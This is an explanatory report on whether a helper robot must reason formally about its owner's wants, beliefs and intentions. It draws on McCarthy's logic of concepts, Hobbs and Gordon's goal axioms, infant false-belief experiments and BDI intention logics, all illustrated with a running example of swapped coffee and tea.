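# Must a robot that acts on its owner's wants reason formally about wants, beliefs and intentions?

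## What it means to reason about what an owner wants

An assistant robot does physical tasks for a person at home or at work, such as fetching, carrying, tidying and opening doors. It is meant to do what its owner wants, but owners usually give short instructions or none, and they are sometimes wrong about where things are. Researchers disagree about what the robot has to store and compute to serve its owner well. Some think it needs an explicit account of the owner's wants and beliefs, with rules for drawing conclusions from it. Others would rely on a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted over many examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Still others think a good robot doesn't need any model of wants.

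Early in artificial intelligence research, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes proposed in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969) that an intelligent program should have a model of the world and answer questions from it. One of the questions they listed was "What does he want?", so they treated a person's wants as part of the world for the program to model.

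### Ana's coffee

Ana keeps coffee in the kitchen cupboard and tea on the shelf. While she is out, her flatmate swaps them, and a robot in the kitchen records the swap on its cameras. Ana comes home wanting coffee and unaware of the swap. She might walk to the cupboard, or she might sit down and tell the robot, "bring me what is in the cupboard". If the robot opens the cupboard for her or follows her instruction literally, she gets tea instead of coffee.

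A *want* is a state of a person that favours some outcome. Ana, for example, wants coffee. A *belief* is what a person takes to be true, whether or not it is. Ana wrongly believes that the coffee is in the cupboard. An *intention* is a course of action that a person has settled on. Ana intends to go to the cupboard, or to have the robot go. She may also want a slice of cake without planning to get one. A want can also remain after an intention fails. When Ana finds tea in the cupboard instead of coffee, she drops her plan but still wants coffee.

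Researchers define these terms slightly differently. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, McCarthy (1983) held that a machine intends to do something when it makes sense to credit it with the belief that it will try to do it. *MindPower* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a set of simulated household scenes for testing robots, uses "desire" where this report uses "want". It defines a desire as a preferred state or goal and an intention as a concrete commitment to act, which is close to the usage above.

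If Ana had watched the swap, she would not have a false belief, and the same walk to the cupboard and the same request would be signs that she wanted tea. Only her belief differs between the two cases, so the robot has to take account of it before it can tell which drink she wants.

In *Eighteen-month-old infants show false belief understanding in an active helping paradigm*, Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello (2009) had a man put a toy caterpillar into one of two boxes. An experimenter then moved it to the other box, either in front of him or while he was out of the room. The man went to the original box and tried to open it, but couldn't. When he had missed the move, 18 of 25 eighteen-month-olds went to the other box, where the toy was. When he had seen it, 21 of 25 went to the box he was trying to open. In that case he knew the toy was elsewhere, so he must have wanted something else.

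*Seventeen-month-olds appeal to false beliefs to interpret others’ referential communication* (Southgate, Chevallier and Csibra, 2010) reports the version with the request. A woman put two unfamiliar objects into two boxes and left, and a second experimenter swapped them. The woman came back, pointed at one of the closed boxes and asked the infant for the object in it. Over three experiments, 28 of 36 infants chose the object in the box she had *not* pointed at. When she had watched the swap, 20 of 24 chose the object in the box she pointed at.

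In *Can 18-Month-Olds Revise Attributed Beliefs?*, Király, Oláh and Kovács (2023) repeated the request experiment, and 14 of 16 infants chose the box the woman had not pointed at. In an added condition, infants discovered after the swap that the woman had been looking in from the next room through a one-way mirror, and 13 of 15 chose the box she pointed at. Király and colleagues acknowledge that other laboratories have failed to reproduce results of this kind, so the age at which children can reason this way remains in dispute. The experiments are useful here mainly for their design, which keeps the person's act the same and varies only what she has had the chance to see.

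Roboticists now give their robots much the same problem. In *MindHelper* (2026), a man named David looks for an apple in the wrong place, and the robot fetches it for him from the refrigerator. *MindHelper* also requires the robot to stay silent as long as a person's false belief does not interfere with what he is doing. This condition is sensible because whether a false belief calls for help depends on what the person wants. If Ana is going to the cupboard for a mug, her mistake about the coffee does no harm yet, and a robot that corrected every error it detected would soon be a nuisance.

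The same problem arises outside kitchens. *BASIS* (2026) describes a computer user who sees an error message about a missing software module, misunderstands the cause, and asks an assistant program for help based on that misunderstanding. Doing exactly what the user asks would fit the user's belief but would not fix the error. The solution is to switch to the correct software environment, which the user did not ask for.

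### Theory of mind and the principle of rationality

Psychologists use the term *theory of mind* for the ability to attribute wants, beliefs and intentions to others and to use these to predict or explain their behavior. Premack and Woodruff (1978) used the word "theory" because nobody can observe such states directly, and because whoever infers them can use them to make predictions. They showed a chimpanzee, Sarah, films of a man struggling to reach bananas, and offered her pairs of photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials. They favored the explanation that Sarah attributed to the man both a want (the banana) and some knowledge of how to get it.

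Premack and Woodruff conceded that this experiment could not rule out other explanations. Sarah might have been completing a sequence familiar from her own life, or she might have put herself in the man's place and picked what she would have done. They describe the second possibility as a theory of mind restricted to purpose, in which the observer attributes a want to the other person but no separate beliefs.

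A robot restricted in this way would misjudge Ana. Suppose it models her wants but has only its own record of where things are. If it assumes she wants coffee, it wrongly predicts that she will walk to the shelf, and if it sees her walk to the cupboard, it wrongly concludes that she wants tea. It also needs a record of where *she* thinks things are.

An assumption that McCarthy called the *principle of rationality* connects wants and beliefs to action: "It will do what it thinks will achieve its goals." The "it" may be a person, an animal or a machine, and its goals can be anything, however foolish. The prediction depends on which goals and beliefs the observer ascribes to it. An observer who thinks that Ana wants coffee and believes it is in the cupboard would predict that she will go to the cupboard.

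An assistant usually has to infer the want from the act, and the principle is less useful for that. Suppose Ana may want coffee or tea, and may believe in the old arrangement or the new one. Of the four combinations, two send her to the cupboard. She goes there if she wants coffee and has missed the swap, or if she wants tea and knows about it. The robot needs other evidence of what she believes, such as its own record that she was out. People also forget, dither and act from habit, so the principle is at best an approximation.

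A robot can reason about what its owner wants without having wants of its own. McCarthy separated this kind of reasoning from the use of mental words to describe machines. Researchers want to give machines theories of knowledge and belief so that the machines can reason about what their users know and want, while users often find mental words the easiest way to describe a machine. McCarthy was willing to say that a thermostat "believes" the room is too cold, though he allowed it only three possible beliefs (too hot, too cold, all right). The thermostat has a goal in this loose sense, but nothing in it represents what anyone else wants.

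He also imagined a more elaborate climate controller that stores each family member's preferred temperature and tracks who is in the room. Both kinds of description apply to it. It holds information about Grandpa's wants, and a child who is too warm may explain that it regards Grandpa as more important than her.

An assistant robot needs something that works as a goal, or it would never act. But that goal can't be an exact copy of its owner's want. If Ana wants to have a cup of coffee and the robot adopts "have a cup of coffee" as its own goal, it will make coffee for itself. Its goal has to be that *Ana* has coffee. Zhang and colleagues build this difference into MindPower, which treats the robot's "desire" as its own goal of giving assistance and records the person's beliefs separately.

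### Predicates, probabilities and reward functions

Three pieces of notation recur in the dispute. The simplest is the *predicate*. Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, explains it as a function that takes a thing and returns true or false: *gray*(x) is true if x is something gray. A predicate can also relate several things. After the swap *At*(coffee, shelf) is true and *At*(coffee, cupboard) is false. *Believes*(Ana, *At*(coffee, cupboard)) is true all the same, because it is a statement about Ana. (Putting one statement inside another like this takes extra machinery in ordinary logic.)

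A robot can represent its uncertainty with a *probability*, a number from 0 to 1 for how likely something is. *BASIS* uses probabilities to work out what a user believes, and weighs each candidate belief by two quantities. The *prior* is how plausible the belief is given what the user has observed and asked for. The *likelihood* is how well the belief would explain the rest of the exchange. In Ana's kitchen, the belief that the coffee is in the cupboard has a high prior, because she put it there and was out when it was moved.

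A *reward function* gives each outcome or action a number for how much it is wanted. A predicate can record that Ana wants coffee, and a reward function can add that she wants it much more than tea, and tea somewhat more than nothing. The robot can combine these numbers with probabilities when it is unsure what she wants. Suppose the drink Ana wants is worth 10 to her and the other drink 2, and the robot puts the probability that she wants coffee at 0.9. Bringing coffee is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 on average, and bringing tea is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8, so the robot should bring coffee even though it is not certain she wants it. These values are invented, and finding the real ones takes most of the effort.

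### Four claims in one

The statement that a robot must reason formally about wants sounds like a single claim. It contains at least four:

1. *Behaviour.* What the robot does should fit what its owner wants.
2. *Information.* Something inside the robot must carry information about her wants, so that its internal state differs when her wants differ.
3. *Representation.* The robot must hold wants and beliefs as explicit representations, that is, as separate items in its memory that stand for them and that a program can inspect, change and combine with others.
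4. *Rules.* The robot must draw conclusions from these items by stated rules, whether of logic or of probability. This is what "formal reasoning" means here.

Accepting the claim about rules means accepting the claims about representation and information as well, but behaviour is a separate matter. If the flatmate programs the robot to bring coffee whenever Ana comes home, it does exactly what she wants on the day of the swap. But it contains nothing about her state of mind that day, so it will still bring coffee on the day she wants tea.

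A system can also fail in the opposite way, by predicting what someone believes but not acting suitably on that prediction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes predicting another's mental states from "functional" theory of mind, which is the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to those predictions. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) cite an experiment in which GPT-4 and PaLM 2 could track what characters in social situations believed but had difficulty turning this into suitable actions. A robot with that weakness might correctly answer that Ana thinks the coffee is in the cupboard, but hand her tea instead of coffee.

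Hu and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement over whether language models have a theory of mind to a confusion between giving the same answers as people and reaching those answers by the same computation. They illustrate this with the mirror test, in which a child or an animal with a red dot on its forehead shows that it recognises its reflection by touching its own forehead. A robot programmed with a single rule, to raise an arm to its forehead whenever it sees a red dot, would pass the test, but we would learn nothing about self-recognition from the result.

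The example shows why good behaviour on a test is weak evidence for any particular mechanism. Hu and colleagues ask whether a machine computes as people do, but an owner like Ana has no stake in that. A robot could handle her wants in a way completely unlike a person's and still bring the right drink every time, even in kitchens it has never been in.

Information without explicit representation is the hardest of these combinations to picture. A neural network turns its inputs into long lists of numbers, which may differ systematically depending on whether Ana saw the swap. Hu and colleagues report work in which the internal numbers of language models carried information about whether a belief was true or false. That work does not show that the network has a separate item for Ana's belief, which a program could find and correct when she says, "oh, I know about the swap".

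*Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) describes a robot that does have such items. It keeps one record of where objects are and a second, estimated record of where the person thinks they are. Using a stated rule, the robot compares the two records and lists any object that is more than a set distance from every object of its kind in the person's record. Ana's coffee would go on the list. A language model then selects the listed objects that matter for what the person is doing, and no stated rule governs that step. The robot therefore fully satisfies the claim about representation, at least for beliefs, but only partly satisfies the claim about rules.

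*From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026), for example, states rules for how beliefs change in stories about two people in a household. Moving an object does not change the belief of someone who is absent. A message can give the person who receives it a false belief. If she checks the place where she thought an object was and it is not there, her belief about its location becomes "unknown", unless she has learned of another place. Under these rules, Ana still believes the coffee is in the cupboard when she comes home. Once she has looked inside and not found it, she no longer has a belief about where it is, which is different from believing that there is no coffee. However, these rules are part of the instructions to a language model, and a model can give the right answers without applying them.

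The main sides in the dispute differ in how many of the four claims they accept. Those who favour logic accept all of them. Those who favour explicit probabilities broadly do too, but they disagree with the logicians about which rules to use. Those who trust learned models accept the claims about behaviour and information and see no need for the other two. Those who think a robot can do without a model of wants accept only the claim about behaviour. McCarthy favoured logic because he thought a program that plans actions for people, where the plans involve what other people will do, must ascribe beliefs, knowledge and goals to them.

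## The view that wants must be objects in a logic

McCarthy (1983), in *The correspondence theory is right for robots*, described a robot servant that would have to ask its owners what they want it to cook, buy supplies when the house runs short, and warn an owner who has made conflicting commitments. He noted that researchers were increasingly writing a program's facts and goals as sentences of mathematical logic, and he wanted people's beliefs and wants written that way too. His reasons start from a machine's need for other people's help.

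### From co-operation to a formal language

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, held that if we want a program to get information and co-operation from people, we will have to make it ascribe knowledge, beliefs and wants to them. His example was a program that plans trips. It has to work out what travel agents and airline reservation computers know, and perhaps treat books as having a passive form of knowledge. The robot in Ana's kitchen would be in the same position if its cameras had missed the swap. It would then have to work out that the flatmate knows where the coffee is. (A Stanford memo of the same title is a poor guide to the argument. McCarthy (1986) explained in a letter to the philosopher Daniel Dennett that his secretary had printed the wrong file, which contained a false start.)

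McCarthy used a simple artificial world to show why a robot could not avoid all this by predicting people as physical systems. The world was the mathematician John Conway's Life, a grid of cells, each in state 0 or 1. A short rule fixes each cell's next state from its present state and those of its eight neighbours. Patterns in the grid can work as computers, so McCarthy imagined robots made of such patterns that know the rule and the exact starting state of their world. They could simulate its history, but the simulation would run slower than the world and never catch up with the present. No faster method of prediction could work for every pattern, because a robot could use it to predict its own next action and then do something else. McCarthy concluded that a successful robot would have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to the other robots and predict their actions by the principle of rationality.

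He admitted that he had no idea how to prove this conclusion. The example rules out exact simulation, but a robot might still predict its neighbours in some other way, such as from regularities in their past behaviour. McCarthy also allowed that ascribing mental states is perhaps never logically required. Wants and beliefs are attractive because people already use them to predict one another, with only the information they can get.

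The next premise is that predicting other people depends on finding out both what they believe and what they want. McCarthy (2000) listed such prediction among the uses of a formal language of knowledge, belief and wanting in *First Order Theories of Individual Concepts and Propositions*, first issued as a Stanford memo in 1979. Another use is working out what one does not know. A robot that can establish that it does not know what Ana wants for dinner has a reason to ask her.

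To help Ana, the robot must combine facts about her wants and beliefs with ordinary facts, such as the coffee being on the shelf. McCarthy therefore wanted one language for all these facts. In the outline of a lecture, McCarthy (1977) proposed treating beliefs, wishes and goals as objects in first-order logic. In this logic, a variable can stand for any object, so one can state rules about all objects or claim that some object exists. If what Ana wants is an object in this sense, the robot can reason about it with the same rules it uses for tins and shelves. Someone who prefers probabilities could accept the argument up to the choice of logic as the language.

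### Why it does not follow that Ana wants tea

A basic rule of logic, that if two expressions stand for the same thing, either can replace the other, can fail for statements about wants. The rule works for dialling. If Pat dialled Mike's telephone number, and Mary's number is the same as Mike's, then Pat dialled Mary's number. McCarthy took from the logician Gottlob Frege the observation that the rule fails for knowledge. Pat may know Mike's number without knowing Mary's, because he doesn't know that they share a telephone.

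The rule breaks down for wants in the same way. Suppose the robot stores Ana's request as a relation between her and a thing:

1. `wants(ana, contents(cupboard))`
2. `contents(cupboard) = tea`
3. Therefore, `wants(ana, tea)`

After the swap both premises seem true, but the conclusion is false.

McCarthy's solution was to add concepts as a further kind of object. A *concept*, in his sense, is an object in the logic that stands for a way of thinking of a thing. By his convention, names for concepts begin with a capital letter and names for things do not. So `mike` is Mike himself and `Mike` is the concept of Mike. The function `denot` leads from a concept to the thing it is a concept of, so `denot Mike = mike`. To state that Pat knows Mike's number, McCarthy wrote:

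`true Know(Pat, Telephone Mike)`

`Telephone Mike` is the concept of Mike's telephone number. `Know(Pat, Telephone Mike)` stands for a proposition, which is also an object, and putting `true` in front of it asserts the proposition. `Telephone Mike` and `Telephone Mary` are different concepts, even though `denot` maps both to the same number. The rule for substituting equals still holds, but it doesn't let the robot replace one concept with the other because they are not equal.

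The abstract of the paper lists wanting among the things that the method can express, but McCarthy worked out his formulas for knowledge, belief and necessity. One can build a formula for wanting on the same pattern. Let `Has(Ana, X)` be the proposition that Ana has X. Her request, "bring me what is in the cupboard", then has two readings:

- `true Want(Ana, Has(Ana, Contents Cupboard))`
- `true Want(Ana, Has(Ana, Concept1 denot Contents Cupboard))`

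On the first reading, Ana wants to have whatever is in the cupboard, under that description. On the second, she wants the particular thing that is there. `denot` maps the concept to that thing, which is tea, and `Concept1` maps the thing back to a standard concept of it, `Tea`. The second formula therefore amounts to `true Want(Ana, Has(Ana, Tea))`. This is false on the day of the swap, but would be true if she had watched the swap and asked for the contents of the cupboard because she wanted tea.

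McCarthy's model for such pairs was a claim about the astronomer Johannes Kepler. When McCarthy wrote, the accepted number of planets was 9. Kepler knew that 9 is composite (a product of smaller whole numbers), but he did not know that the number of planets is composite. McCarthy considered it a major virtue of his notation that it can express both readings of such sentences and distinguish them.

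Even with the false conclusion blocked, a robot that acts on the first reading still brings Ana tea instead of coffee. It also has to take account of what she thinks is in the cupboard. McCarthy's expression `Denot(Peter, X)` could help. It stands for a concept of what Peter thinks the value of X is, and McCarthy used it to translate "Your yacht is longer than Peter thinks it is", though he was not certain the translation was correct. In the kitchen, `Denot(Ana, Contents Cupboard)` is `Coffee`, and `denot` maps that concept to the coffee on the shelf. If Ana were clearing out the cupboard, however, she really would want whatever was in it, so the robot still needs evidence about which reading she meant.

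Because concepts are objects, the robot can also hold general rules about them. One might be:

`∀P X L (true Want(P, Has(P, X)) ∧ true Believe(P, At(X, L)) ∧ ¬true At(X, L) → should_bring(denot X, denot P))`

Here ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then". In words, if a person wants to have something and believes it is somewhere it is not, the robot should bring it to her. The rule applies to Ana's coffee. When she goes to the cupboard for a mug that is there, the rule does not apply, so the robot leaves her alone. McCarthy suspected that we might be able to state particular facts without treating concepts as objects, but that it might be impossible to state general principles that way.

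Propositions can also contain other propositions. `Believe(Flatmate, Want(Ana, Has(Ana, Tea)))` is the proposition that the flatmate believes Ana wants tea, which might explain why the flatmate put the tea where Ana usually looks. Modal logics, which treat "wants that" as an operator on sentences, can also handle such cases. McCarthy preferred his own method because it leaves ordinary first-order logic unchanged. Many problem-solving programs of the time already used that logic, and facts about wants could be added without rewriting a robot's knowledge of tins and shelves.

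McCarthy called the paper preliminary and translated sentences instead of giving a full set of axioms. Lewis Creary showed him that the notation could not express every reading of "Pat knows that Mike knows what Joan last asserted". McCarthy thought the remedy was probably to add concepts of concepts. He also left open when two concepts count as one. "Ana has coffee" and "it is not the case that Ana does not have coffee" are true in the same circumstances, but a robot's designer still has to decide whether they are one object of wanting or two. McCarthy doubted that either ordinary usage or usefulness in AI would settle such questions and recommended studying both options.

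### The want between hunger and eating

The robot might not need to store wants if it could go straight from what it observes to what it does. McCarthy (1989), in *Notes on Cognitive Theories of Motivation*, examined this shortcut for a program's own wants. The program stores its beliefs as sentences of logic and infers further sentences from them. Reasoning alone doesn't make the program act, so he added a subroutine that looks for sentences of the form `decide_to_do(x)`. When one appears and the program can do x at once, the subroutine makes the program do it.

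The simplest rule for eating leads directly from the stomach to the act:

`empty_stomach → decide_to_do(eat)`

McCarthy compared this to a reflex. The program eats, but it has no want, and if someone asked whether it was hungry it would not answer that it was, because its memory contains no such sentence. He then broke the rule in two:

`empty_stomach ∧ other conditions → want(eat)`

`want(eat) ∧ other conditions → decide_to_do(eat)`

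He called the added want "not logically fundamental". The rules can be joined again into one, in which an empty stomach and both sets of conditions lead to eating and `want(eat)` no longer appears. But he thought the want might be "practically essential" if an empty stomach should not always produce a desire to eat, and the desire should not always lead to eating at once.

The same split is useful for someone else's wants. Suppose five signs, such as yawning or taking out her favourite mug, each suggest that Ana wants coffee, and the robot might respond in four ways, depending on the circumstances: bring the coffee, open the right door, put the kettle on or tell her about the swap. Linking every sign directly to every response would take 5 × 4 = 20 rules. With the want in between, the robot needs only nine, five from the signs to the want and four from the want to the responses. If Ana stops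 drinking coffee in the evening, the programmer can add that condition once, at the want, instead of changing twenty rules. This only works if the right response depends on the want and not on the sign that revealed it. If a yawn calls for strong coffee and the favourite mug does not, the robot needs either some direct rules or a more detailed want.

### Wants without exact definitions

None of these formulas defines wanting, and McCarthy thought no complete definition was possible. In *Approximate Objects and Approximate Theories*, he called things like the wishes of the United States *approximate objects*. An approximate concept may have sufficient conditions and necessary conditions, but it has none that are both. McCarthy contrasted his weight, which scales measure precisely enough for medical advice, with his purposes, which he thought almost any discussion would show to be imprecise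 and ambiguous.

If Ana sincerely asks for coffee, that may be enough to show that she wants it. If she would refuse a cup when she had no other reason to refuse, she doesn't want it. But if she hasn't thought about coffee and would happily drink some if it appeared, there may be no fact about whether she already wants it, however closely the robot watches her.

A vague concept can still appear in statements that are definitely true. Climbers reached the top of Mount Everest in 1953, although nobody can say of every rock whether it is part of the mountain. McCarthy's example of a want was that in 1990 the United States wanted Iraq to withdraw from Kuwait. People inferred this from the statements of officials and the sending of troops to Saudi Arabia, and correctly predicted that the United States would do something about it. Here he did write formulas for wanting, including these two:

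`Says(entity, Wants(entity, x)) → wants(entity, x)`

`wants(x, y) → ∃z (Does(x, z) ∧ Achieves(z, y))`

The symbol ∃ means "there is". According to the first rule, anyone who claims to want something does want it. According to the second, anyone who wants something does something that achieves it. Both rules fail for Ana. She can say she wants what is in the cupboard when she really wants coffee, and on the day of the swap her attempt to get coffee fails. McCarthy acknowledged that he had left out necessary qualifications.

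The main advantage of an approximate want is that one can use it without knowing the underlying details. McCarthy (1986), in *Approximate theories*, gave the example of the Reagan administration wanting hostages released. One could use that want to explain the administration's conduct without having heard of Oliver North, an official involved. Similarly, the robot can use "Ana wants coffee" without a theory of her brain.

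Some approximate concepts become exact in a narrow setting. McCarthy noted that within one grocery, an object may be a lemon if and only if it is a small yellow fruit. "Wants coffee" might become nearly as exact in a kitchen with two drinks and an owner who always has one of them after work. Examples like Ana's therefore make the logic of wants look easier than it would be in a real household.

Since there is no definition to apply, the robot needs another way to tell good ascriptions from bad ones. McCarthy proposed criteria that apply to a whole set of beliefs at once, including beliefs that express goals. The beliefs should be as consistent as possible, the behaviour should make sense given the goals, and a simple ascription is better than an elaborate one. He compared the task to solving a cryptogram. Codebreakers never prove that a solution is unique, but they almost never find two different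 solutions unless the message is very short. Ana's single walk to the cupboard is like a very short message, because it fits two combinations of want and belief.

With an approximate theory, the robot can also judge claims about what Ana would have done, such as that she would have gone to the shelf if she had wanted tea. If the theory has one entry for her want and another for her belief, the robot can change the want, keep the belief and work out the answer. The claim is harder to assess as one about the whole world, because an Ana who wanted tea might have differed in other ways too. McCarthy thought that people often settle such questions by using approximate theories. Two ski instructors can agree that a pupil would not have fallen with bent knees, because they share a theory of skiing and don't need to imagine a complete alternative world.

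### Axioms for goals

McCarthy left most of the rules about wants unwritten. Hobbs and Gordon, in *Goals in a Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology*, wrote many of them as axioms in first-order logic. They aimed to capture how people think they think, rather than how minds actually work. In their theory, the object of a goal is an *eventuality*, a state or event that may or may not occur. `goal(e, a)` means that agent `a` has eventuality `e` as a goal.

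They build up their central axiom in stages. In a more compact notation than theirs, the first version is:

`goal(e2, a) ∧ cause(e1, e2) → goal(e1, a)`

If an agent has a goal, she also has as a goal anything that would cause it. Let e2 be Ana's having coffee. Going to the shelf would now get her coffee, so the axiom wrongly gives her the goal of going to the shelf. Hobbs and Gordon correct this by requiring the agent to believe in the causal link, whether or not it exists:

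`goal(e2, a) ∧ cause′(e0, e1, e2) ∧ believe(a, e0) → goal(e1, a)`

The extra term e0 stands for the state of e1's causing e2, so Ana can have a belief about that state. She falsely believes that going to the cupboard would get her coffee, so she has the goal of going there. This prediction is right, and the axiom requires her false belief to produce it.

Hobbs and Gordon then add that wanting e2 *causes* the agent to want e1. The robot can therefore explain that Ana wants to open the cupboard because she wants coffee. They also add a condition called `etc`, which makes the axiom a default that further information can overturn. This is necessary because there are usually several ways to reach a goal. Ana knows that she could get coffee at a café, but she has not adopted the goal of going to one. The condition keeps the axiom from being false, but it leaves open which way Ana will choose, and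 the robot needs to know that to help her in time.

They call e1 a *subgoal* of e2. A robot that records this relation won't mistake a means for an end. Once Ana has her coffee, the robot has no reason to open the cupboard for her. The distinction matters because "goal" covers more than the outcomes a person finds attractive. *In search of a principled theory of the ‘value’ of knowledge* points out that turning off the light can be an important goal without giving any particular pleasure.

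Hobbs and Gordon use subgoals to define trying. An agent tries to reach a goal when she carries out a subgoal of it *because* it is a subgoal. In their example, Pat wants to meet Chris and drives to a grocery store where, unknown to Pat, Chris is shopping. The drive may lead to a meeting, but Pat is not trying to meet Chris. An agent who tries succeeds if her attempt causes the outcome and fails if the outcome does not occur. A student who studies for an exam and gets a zero, but passes the course because the professor gives everyone an A as a political protest, has been lucky and has neither succeeded nor failed.

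If a robot sees Ana walk to the cupboard, works out that she wants coffee and brings it from the shelf, she hasn't failed, because she has her coffee. Whether she has succeeded depends on whether her walk caused her to get it. In a sense it did, since the robot would not have acted otherwise. But Hobbs and Gordon take the cause to be whichever contributing factor people regard as central in the context, so the definitions alone do not settle whether she succeeded. A robot that kept track of which of Ana's plans work would need a rule for such cases. Without one, it might conclude that walking to the cupboard is still a good way for her to get coffee.

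McCarthy's 1989 notes break off as he turns to the idea that all desires serve a general desire for welfare. Hobbs and Gordon similarly propose that every agent has one top goal, which they call thriving, and that all her other goals are subgoals of it. They leave thriving undefined because people and cultures differ so much about it. The top goal helps them to say when one goal is more important than another. If coffee is Ana's only reason for opening the cupboard, coffee is more important to her than opening it. If she wants both coffee and a nap, and neither is a means to the other, this comparison does not rank them. A robot that can help her with only one of them still needs a way to choose, and Hobbs and Gordon acknowledge that the problem of priorities remains.

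Researchers still write axioms of this general kind. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) treats beliefs, desires and intentions as distinct mental entities. It has axioms for each, and for how they arise and change.

### Representing a want and having one

McShea's *Machine wanting* (2013) raises a different objection to combining logic with wants. McShea argues that wants are physical things or events, not propositions, so no chain of pure logic can end in a want. A machine that only did logic would therefore never want anything, and its behaviour would not be goal-directed as deliberate human behaviour is.

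Even if this is right, it doesn't undermine McCarthy's case for assistants. The robot has to conclude that *Ana* wants coffee, which is a proposition about her. A doctor can conclude that a patient has a fever without having one, and the fever is still a physical state. Likewise, a sentence in the robot's memory can correctly describe Ana's want without being a want.

The objection applies more directly to the robot's own motivation, since a robot that knows what Ana wants must still act on it. McCarthy accepted part of the point in his 1989 notes, observing that if the program's original axioms never mentioned `decide_to_do`, its conclusions would not mention it either. Sinhababu's *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended* defends a similar principle about people, that reasoning can change a person's desires only if a desire is among its premises. McCarthy's program acts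 because its designer supplies an axiom about what to do and a subroutine that carries out the decision. An assistant's designer can likewise supply the goal of helping Ana, so the robot doesn't have to derive it from facts about her.

Philosophers disagree about whether such a machine would have wants of its own. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* examines four main views of desire and finds, on the whole, good reasons to accept that realistic AI systems can have desires. McShea thinks goal-directed systems need a larger field that steers a smaller thing moving within it and brings it back when it strays. McShea allows that the field could be virtual, so an ordinary computer might simulate behaviour driven by wants, though a physical field might work better.

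## What logics of desire and intention get right and wrong

Once a robot has stored the fact that Ana wants coffee, it needs rules for what else it may conclude about her wants. McCarthy treated the objects of wants as concepts and left most of these rules open. Other researchers have treated a want as truth in a set of possible worlds, as a relation to a stored sentence, as a preference between outcomes, or as a rule with exceptions. The choice determines which further wants the robot will ascribe to Ana, including some she does not have.

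### Wants as truth in every favoured world

A *possible world* is a complete way things might be. In one world Ana has coffee and it is raining, and in another she has coffee and it is dry. Let G be the set of worlds in which things go as Ana would like. The simplest logic of wanting needs only one definition:

`Want(p)` is true if and only if p is true in every world in G.

If it rains in some of these worlds and not in others, Ana has no want about the weather. Logicians call `Want` a *modal operator*. It attaches to a sentence, as "not" does, without naming the sentence or turning it into an object.

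Suppose Ana asks for what is in the cupboard, which is actually tea. Like McCarthy's concepts, the operator blocks the conclusion that she wants tea, because the cupboard contains coffee in the worlds she has in mind.

Other conclusions follow whether or not we like them. Suppose that q follows logically from p:

1. Ana wants p, so p is true in every world in G.
2. Wherever p is true, q is true as well.
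3. So q is true in every world in G, and Ana wants q.

*Closure under consequence* is the rule that whoever wants something also wants everything that follows from it. The rule can be useful when Ana wants coffee and a biscuit, because the robot can conclude that she wants a biscuit and bring one even if the coffee has run out. But "Ana has coffee or tea" follows from "Ana has coffee", so if she wants coffee, by this rule she also wants coffee or tea. A robot that tries to satisfy every want on its list could satisfy that one by bringing her tea.

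A worse result follows when Ana wants coffee at eleven at night and knows that it will keep her awake. Being awake does not follow from having coffee by logic alone, so the argument needs a further assumption, that Ana thinks every world in G is possible, which keeps her goals realistic. If she believes that coffee will keep her awake, it does so in every world she thinks possible, and therefore in every world in G. She has coffee in all the worlds in G, so she is awake in all of them. By the definition, she "wants" to be awake, and a robot that believed this might wake her after she fell asleep.

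*Pro-attitudes* calls this the *side-effect problem* and gives the usual example of someone who has the goal of going to the dentist but not of suffering pain.

### Keeping side effects out of intentions

In *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) tried to show how an agent can foresee side effects without intending them. They kept the assumption that goal worlds are among the worlds the agent thinks possible, and defined intention by how long the agent keeps a goal. In the strictest version, she keeps it until she believes that she has achieved it or that she can't.

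Ana's coffee passes this test, because she will keep trying to get it until she has it or believes there is none. Being awake may fail the test. Suppose she learns that the tin contains decaffeinated coffee. She no longer expects to be awake, so being awake is no longer one of her goals, even though she has neither achieved it nor found it impossible. It was therefore never a lasting goal, and she did not intend it.

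Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, objected that this solution depends on the agent changing her mind. If Ana *always* believes that coffee will keep her awake, being awake remains her goal for as long as having coffee does. They also pointed out that, under Cohen and Levesque's assumption, people adopt as a goal whatever they think is inevitable, such as the earth being round.

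Rao and Georgeff's BDI (belief, desire and intention) logic gives each agent separate sets of belief, goal and intention worlds. Each world is a tree, with a single past and a future that branches where the agent has a choice. For every belief world there must be a goal world that is a pruned copy of it, containing only the branches the agent would like to follow, so the agent believes that its goals are possible. For every goal world there must be an intention world, pruned further to the branches the agent has committed to.

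The rule does not work in reverse. There may be extra goal worlds that are not copies of any belief world, including one where Ana has coffee and sleeps soundly. One such world is enough to solve the problem, because being awake is then not true in *every* goal world. This statement is consistent in their logic, however firmly Ana holds the belief:

`GOAL(coffee) ∧ BEL(coffee always keeps her awake) ∧ ¬GOAL(awake)`

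Ana can still use her belief when she plans. Rao and Georgeff noted that a patient who intends to visit the dentist can decide to bring a strong painkiller. Similarly, the robot could ask Ana whether she would like decaffeinated coffee.

The logic permits Ana to want coffee without wanting to be awake, but it also permits her to want both, as it should, since she might have work to finish by morning. The robot needs other evidence to tell these cases apart. Rao and Georgeff also kept closure within goals and within intentions, so if Ana has p and "if p then q" as goals, she has q as a goal too. Every logical truth is also among her goals, including "if coffee, then coffee or tea", so if she wants coffee, she still wants coffee or tea. They mentioned a weaker logic that would avoid some of this, but chose the traditional one.

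*Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics* acknowledges that Rao and Georgeff's logic solves the side-effect problems but captures only a weak form of the asymmetry thesis. This thesis, from the philosopher Michael Bratman, holds that it is irrational to intend something while believing that one won't do it, but that it can be rational to intend something without believing that one will. Cohen and Levesque's logic captures some aspects of the thesis faithfully but does not solve every side-effect problem.

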